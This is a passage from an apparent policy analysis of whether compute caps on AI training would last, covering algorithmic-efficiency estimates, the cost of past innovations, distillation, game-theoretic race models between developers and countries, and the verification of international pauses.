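*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips. The rest came from algorithmic efficiency, meaning better model designs, data and training techniques that reduce the operations needed for a given result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a more recent example from Alibaba, whose small Qwen3 model outperformed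 a large Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability usually falls vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated that it had fallen threefold a year, counting only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI guesses 20-fold, with a range of twofold to 200-fold.

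The estimates disagree partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and partly because the estimates measure different things. MIRI measures how quickly followers catch up with existing capabilities. Followers can copy, so they can progress faster than developers at the frontier. Under a cap, an outsider may be trying to build something that no one has built yet, so MIRI's rate may be too high there.

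Suppose a model would need 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. The number of years until a developer can build it under a cap is log(10^27 / cap) / log(yearly improvement factor). The table assumes that the cap doesn't change the rate of improvement and that nobody exceeds the cap.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP | Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
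|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 estimate | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 12 months | 3 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest average | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Making the cap a hundred times stricter only triples the time it lasts. To delay the model further, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 after three years, and it would then apply to far more developers.

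A threshold meant to pick out only the largest developers has to rise instead, because their training runs keep growing. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

### What past innovations cost to find

If a cap also slowed the search for better methods, it would last longer than the table implies. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, investigated how much compute past discoveries had taken. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations for every model the researchers had trained, including variants trained for comparison. He also estimated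 the combined speed of their chips.

Some important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them all in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. The work may still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory among chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit on operations would have allowed that work, but a limit of eight H100s would have prevented it.

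Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its leading model of 2019. Both caps are extremely strict. By comparison, repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably wouldn't slow it much in China either.

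However, experiments are getting larger. Excluding innovations that needed hardly any operations, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A limit on research compute near those levels might slow progress, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP on each training run would still allow most such experiments.

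The finding that half would survive is hard to interpret. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on a method may not include the compute-intensive work of testing it at scale. Barnett's catalogue also omits post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimates of the compute used are therefore probably too low. But the researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap they would have run smaller experiments, dropped unpromising ones sooner and perhaps looked for different kinds of improvement. The compute used to develop an innovation in the past doesn't show whether or how researchers would have found it under a cap.

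The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few have mattered far more than the rest.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced this gain. When they removed improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Including other improvements described in the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

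They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer had made training about 350 times as efficient. That switch and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

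The Transformer could have been developed under both of Barnett's caps, but developers who had to stay under them would have gained much less from it. A cap could also hinder discovery. For example, researchers got the first version of the rule for balancing model size and training data wrong, partly because they had derived it from small models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may slow both the discovery of better methods and the gains from using them.

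The study's largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the figure of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would let researchers test methods at far larger scales than the study did. They would miss only methods whose benefits first appear in runs above the cap.

Improvements in data may be easier to find under a cap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was only about 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would keep the model in the table out of reach for five years. But small experiments miss much of the value of design work, because Patel and Han think such work mainly made very large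 runs possible. Developers would have less use for it under a cap, but they could still test ways of filtering data on small models. The gains from filtering may be smaller for large models, though, and there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed supply of text.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the dependence on compute into an equation. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, then

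dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When experiment compute E grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

If experiment compute (E) stops growing, efficiency still improves, but more and more slowly. Suppose efficiency had been growing tenfold a year and, for simplicity, that β is 1. After the freeze, efficiency would improve 3.3-fold in the first year and take nearly four years to improve tenfold, so the 10^26 cap in the table would last nearly four years instead of one. A cap on individual runs wouldn't have this effect by itself, because developers could keep adding chips for smaller experiments.

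The equation assumes that progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the number or skill of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models trained AI systems doing more and more of the research on a fixed stock of chips. In 49% of simulations, progress kept accelerating without more chips or human researchers. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in this result. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't show that a freeze would fail.

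### Can developers with less compute find better methods?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Such labs have some reasons to innovate. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A lab with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky method fails, so it may try methods that the leaders avoid.

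The leaders have larger advantages, because they can run many more experiments and gain more from methods that work best at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide their growth, and reasoning models.

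Copying is of limited help to followers because the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. A follower that learned a new method on the day of a model's release might still need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully close the gap with them, but says the evidence is limited.

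Under a cap on individual runs, American developers would lose the advantage of larger runs but keep their advantage in experiments. They would probably still find most of the new methods that work below the cap.

### Who gains from better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. In their example, a large investor is the first to develop a new capability. As training gets cheaper, a medium-sized company can afford the same capability, and later an individual can. By then the large investor is still ahead because it has moved on to something better.

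The leader loses this advantage where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have mostly helped others catch up. A FLOP cap has a similar but weaker effect. Covered developers can still build better models as methods improve, but they can no longer stay ahead by using more compute.

Suppose a covered developer trains at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, while an outsider starts at 2.5 × 10^25 and doubles its compute every year. After two years their runs are the same size, and after three the outsider's is twice as large. If both use the same methods, faster progress in efficiency doesn't change who is ahead, because it helps both equally. After the second year, the covered developer stays ahead only if its methods are better. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a one-year lead in methods has the same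 effect as ten times the compute.

Much therefore depends on whether the covered developer can keep its methods secret. Leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff changing employers and independent discovery.

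Under a cap on individual runs, covered developers might use their spare chips to look for better training methods. If those methods got out, an outsider could use them in runs above the cap, and a method that works best at large scale could help the outsider more than the company that invented it. But leading developers already have a strong reason to look for efficient methods because compute is so expensive, so a cap might not increase their efforts by much.

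If the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, a developer outside the cap with only enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would wait 12 months to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The wait would shrink to about 10 months if the cap led covered developers to raise that rate to 15-fold and their methods spread. It would grow to about 17 months if the cap slowed the rate to fivefold. Nobody has measured which is more likely. A cap on individual runs seems more likely to speed up efficiency research, and a cap on research compute more likely to slow it, so capping individual runs carries more risk of this kind of leakage.

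### Capability that a FLOP threshold can miss

A threshold can also fail because developers find ways to improve a model without a larger main training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. A threshold set between those two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

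Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. The 10^27 model in the table exceeds the 10^26 cap by the same factor. A cap could include post-training compute, but it would still miss gains from methods that use few extra operations.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws such as the EU's AI Act relied too heavily on the size of the main training run. At the time, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs, and some researchers expected pre-training to stop producing gains. OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems, according to SemiAnalysis, so large runs still matter. Compute thresholds may still catch many of the strongest models but miss some that developers improved in other ways.

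Distillation can bring a capability below a compute threshold, because developers usually don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original language model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Much smaller copies lose more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, but a version distilled into a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 29%. Distillation would mainly spread existing capabilities under a worldwide cap, but under a national cap even covered developers could distill a stronger foreign model.

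Developers can also use more compute for inference, for instance by letting a model reason for longer. A cap on training doesn't count this compute, though steady improvement from inference usually takes exponentially more of it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that threefold gain to distillation.

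MIRI considers the cost of inference a weak barrier to misuse, citing a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied that costs matter more for tasks that models can barely do. Barnett suggests that if a dangerous task needed an enormous amount of inference, it might be possible only in large data centres that governments already monitored.

Legislators could write a rule that counts post-training compute and the compute used to develop any model the developer distills, but enforcing it would be harder. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute. None has an independent technical way to check the figures, or to detect a developer that stays under a threshold by distilling another model or splitting its training between providers.

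## What economic models of racing predict

How much a restriction helps outsiders depends on their chips and methods, and on how everyone responds to it. A leader may take less care as a rival gets closer, and a rival may change its pace when the leader does. Economists study these responses with formal models in which each developer makes the best choice for itself given what the others do. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Nobody has measured most of the inputs to these models, such as the monthly risk of a catastrophe, so modelers use illustrative values based on judgement. The direction of a result, and the conditions that would reverse it, are therefore more reliable than the numbers.

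### How competition affects care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how quickly the team could develop the AI if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety lowers a team's score, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up and e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival that wins safely. If the winner took more care than this, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the chance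 of avoiding disaster is 50%. If a cap halved the lead, the chance would fall to 25%. In the model, the danger also increases when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about each other.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when compute gets more expensive. A cap isn't a price rise, but it too makes further capability cost more. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

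performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance.

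When the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance scales faster than safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the higher price leads every developer to halve the compute it uses for performance and for safety. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by 19%, because weaker systems are easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work matters more.

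Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models' harmlessness improved with size about as much as their helpfulness did. That result would favour cheap compute, but the harmlessness of a 2022 chatbot is a poor guide to the safety of AI that does research.

In this model, giving cheaper compute to the more careful developer often backfires when that developer is only slightly more careful than its rival. The rival falls behind and cuts corners to stay competitive, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for this. Sometimes it is better to subsidise the less careful developer, because it then faces less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

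Larger differences between developers can change the answer. If one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, helping its competitor is better, as long as only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A subsidy so large that the other developers can hardly compete also works, because the favoured developer can then be both first and careful.

A cap that binds only the careful developer is roughly the reverse of a subsidy to that developer. Since such a subsidy can raise or lower safety, the model gives no general reason to expect the cap to reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many sets of values, not by proof. Their model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, so it can't show whether a cap would attract newcomers.

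### When a leader can wait for its rival

The race models above let each developer choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the firm gets further above the threshold.

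Until then, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

where a is larger than b. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race forever. In the other, called pacing, the firm behind always races, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as the threshold does. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing from the threshold would be. The last two columns use their example values, a = 2 and b = 1.

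| Effective hazard | What can last | If g = 0.5 | If g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the two limits | Either | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing, but not universal racing | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. In one example, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, its rival is at 0.10, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Waiting is worthwhile for the leader if both firms then pace. But if the rival will race regardless, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, so the leader races.

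Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. A leader far above the safety threshold may still race forever, because safety research would take too long to catch up and its existing AI model would stay dangerous in the meantime.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a much simpler game, so they don't depend on the exact form of Fudenberg and Koh's equations. In this game, each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each, while one that is unsafe alone earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium if the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, and mutual safety is the only one if the risk is above 92.1%. Between those figures, both are equilibria. The thresholds are this high because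 of the payoffs chosen for the game, and they aren't forecasts for AI.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. If a rival can see only released models, a firm that breaks its promise can build a lead before the rival responds. That lead equals (1 − g) times the delay between development and release. Pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, and can last at any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies. Armstrong and colleagues' opposite result, that information increases danger, applies to a race in which each team chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't respond if a rival later cuts corners.

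Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. However, their model omits the main difficulty for a leader worried about careless rivals. It measures both firms against the same safety threshold, and it doesn't include a less careful follower or a third firm that might enter while the other two hold back.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three companies. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its growing compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety and the rest to serving customers. Safety research makes every later model less dangerous, so delay gives it more time to reduce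 the risk. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, a company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

A company will accept one more month of delay only if this reduces risk by enough. Gan measures the reduction, V, in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. For a racing company the condition is

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

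N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects impatience, π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to win, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. If a common rule sets every company's research share, the condition is only V ≥ r, because no company gains on the others by hurrying and the rule accounts for the danger to all of them.

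With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company demands 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. The common rule requires 0.25% a month, 1/33 as much.

| Behaviour | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | | 57% |
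| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows almost to a stop, the other two slow a little in response, but the industry's risk falls only 27% as much as it would under the common rule. But when one company slows only slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business; otherwise they speed up.

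The first row of the table is an assumption. The 18-month takeoff and 75% risk are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The model then produced the 69-month takeoff under the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain. If takeoff takes 36 months when companies race, the rule extends it to 84. The model can't be fitted to takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes companies choose the 50% share. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

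In this model, the race gets faster and riskier as more companies enter. Two companies would take about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four or five would take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. Each additional company gives the others one more rival to beat, and each company takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow this race, because it does not limit the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. If its audits led every company to raise the share spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Racing companies would undo some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%.

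The race could also end if every company published its discoveries immediately, so that none could get ahead. But foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this model, could read them too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower and finds that after about 13.6 months it would overtake a group of companies spending 0.06% of their compute on capability research. The 69-month takeoff would therefore need the follower's cooperation.

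### A follower that learns from the leader

In the model with a foreign follower, capability runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The follower makes progress in two ways each month:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and δ is 0.106 in Gan's scenario. The leader halts at 0 while the follower is at −0.0585, so the gap is 0.0585. Diffusion initially contributes 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062 a month, and the follower's own research adds about 0.0014. At that combined speed, the follower would close the gap in under eight months.

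But diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, but not by enough to offset the weaker diffusion. Working through the equation month by month gives these figures.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Own research, per month | Diffusion, per month | Total, per month |
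|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0058 |
| 6 | 0.0229 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0046 |
| 9 | 0.0105 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The follower was only six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. If its research speed stayed constant at a, closing a gap G would take ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, or about 16 months with a = 0.0014. Growing compute and better models shorten this by about four months.

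Gan chose the two speeds to reproduce the six-month lag and the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up, so the model's twelve months don't confirm that estimate. The model does imply that, for both figures to be right, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If it supplies less, a follower six months behind catches up sooner.

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Time to catch up |
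|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

The top row looks optimistic for the United States. Research speed in this model grows with the square root of compute, so the follower in that row does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese companies' compute at a sixteenth to a tenth of the American total. If both countries devote similar shares of their compute to research, Chinese research would run at 0.25 to 0.32 times the American speed. That is closest to the second row, which would leave the United States about nine months.

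The model also implies leakage of −50%, because a twelve-month halt delays the follower by about six months. But Gan assumes that the halt doesn't affect the follower's own research, whereas the entry argument is that a halt would bring the follower customers, staff and chips. By the equation above, the follower would have to do its own research nearly four times as fast from the first day of the halt to bring leakage up to zero. Under the square-root rule, that would take about 14 times as much research compute. A follower that depended less on diffusion would need a smaller increase.

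A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead for as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same level of capability. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 0.5% instead and puts a quarter of its compute into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The leader can also gain time by obstructing the follower. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds nearly three months.

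### Pacing rules when the rival keeps racing

A rule that makes the leader safer can still increase the total risk if the follower causes a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares rules by assuming that the follower races throughout and that its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, while a safety floor only moves compute from customers to safety. A lag on research models makes a company use an older model for its AI research. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors estimate the monthly danger, and the company slows down just enough to stay below the limit and puts the freed compute into safety.

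The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country. In the middle column, danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's AI. In the last column, the follower's danger continues until it completes its takeoff too.

| Rule for the leader | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
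|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability, 25% for safety) | 41% | 86% |
| Safety floor of 25% | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling reduces the risk from the leader alone from 75% to 65%, and the lag reduces it to 68%. But both raise the global risk because they slow the leader mostly in the second half of the capability scale, where Gan puts three-quarters of the danger. Progress accelerates during takeoff, so this half takes only about three months at full speed. Slowing the leader there gives the follower time to get close at the most dangerous level of capability, with less safety knowledge than the leader. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points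 in an unrestricted race to 36 under the lag and 47 under the ceiling.

Compute floors slow the leader from the beginning, when its models are less dangerous, and give more compute to safety research throughout. The follower then spends less time at the dangerous stage before the leader finishes. Slowing the leader too much removes this advantage. If the floors leave only 0.85% of compute for capability research, the global risk is 67%, and nearly all of it comes from the follower.

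The pause does best in the middle column, but only if the freed compute goes to safety research. If it all goes to customers, safety research stops too, and the follower overtakes the leader. The safety floor has a smaller effect than compute floors, but it takes nothing from capability research, so the leader keeps its whole lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that, with a single developer, taking compute for safety from customers and using more of it early could reduce the risk from 75% to 51%. Customers would give up about two months' worth of services, measured at the average level during takeoff.

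The ceiling's poor result assumes that the company waits until the limit binds. In the ceilings paper, Gan describes how a company could instead prepare, by first putting all its compute into safety and then following its original development path late. Because compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can develop at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. This works only if safety research is productive enough. Without further safety knowledge, the final model in that scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and nobody knows how long it would take to reduce the danger that much. The scenario includes the rival only as a deadline, so the paper doesn't test this strategy against a follower that keeps racing.

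The ranking depends heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. In the last column of the table, every rule leaves a risk of at least 86%, because a follower with poor safety eventually completes its own takeoff. Making the follower safer then matters more than the choice of rule. With somewhat looser compute floors, which leave 7.7% for capability research, the risk is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, or to 35% if the follower instead adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. These large effects rest on an assumption that nobody has tested, but they suggest that a leader should publish its safety research even while it keeps its other methods secret.

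### Why an agreement weakens as compute grows

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumes development after two years has far more compute than it had at the start, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

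Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement.

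To keep the chance of detection at 32%, inspectors need a monthly detection rate of 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months, so they must work faster as that time shrinks. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost, this limits the detection rate to 0.056 a month.

| Months since the pause began | Time for a cheat to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Within the limit of 0.056? |
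|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The two rates become equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Small changes in the assumptions change this date substantially.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
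|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never holds |
| Takeoff at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
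| The game uses the 75% scenario's own risks | 10.4, and not before 6.1 |
| The game uses the risks of a 25% scenario | 0.1 |

The last two rows are the most troubling. Gan's main example assumes governments see a 40% risk if both countries race, which is lower than the risk used in the rest of the model. If they believed the risk was about 80%, the leader would at first be too frightened to resume development after catching the other country cheating, so its threat to do so wouldn't be credible. The threat could work only after several months of safety research had made racing less deadly. If governments believed the risk was much lower, they would gain too little from cooperating to justify the inspections.

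In Gan's scenario, a leader that never discovered the follower's cheating and resumed on schedule after 36 months would still finish takeoff first, even though Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. The follower would fall behind again because it would lose the benefit of diffusion once it was ahead, and its own research is slow. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to gain a military advantage.

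Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far longer than a pause could last in the main example. Cheaper monitoring would help, as would inspections that become more frequent over time. The hardwired pause would address the cause more directly by stopping a cheat's training compute from growing, although better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

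## Domestic rules designed to limit leakage

A government acting alone can decide what its own developers may do and how well they must protect their work, but it can't inspect its rivals. Outsiders gain from a domestic restriction mainly by winning customers, copying or stealing models, and renting chips. No single rule prevents all of this, so most proposals combine several.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

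The AI Futures Project drafted its options for the US government in about a week in July 2026 and calls them tentative. It suggests that the government start with the simplest option and move on to rules that need more preparation. It also suggests using either minimum compute shares or a lag on research models, but not both.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by letting companies use their compute only to serve outside customers. Rivals would have no new American models to copy or steal, and customers would have little reason to leave until someone else offered a better model. But foreign developers would continue their own research. American companies might prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways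 to run models.

Rules that set minimum shares of a company's compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, would let training resume. The large customer share would keep prices down and leave less room for a new competitor. But companies would also sell more model outputs that rivals could train on, and their published research might contain methods useful to those rivals.

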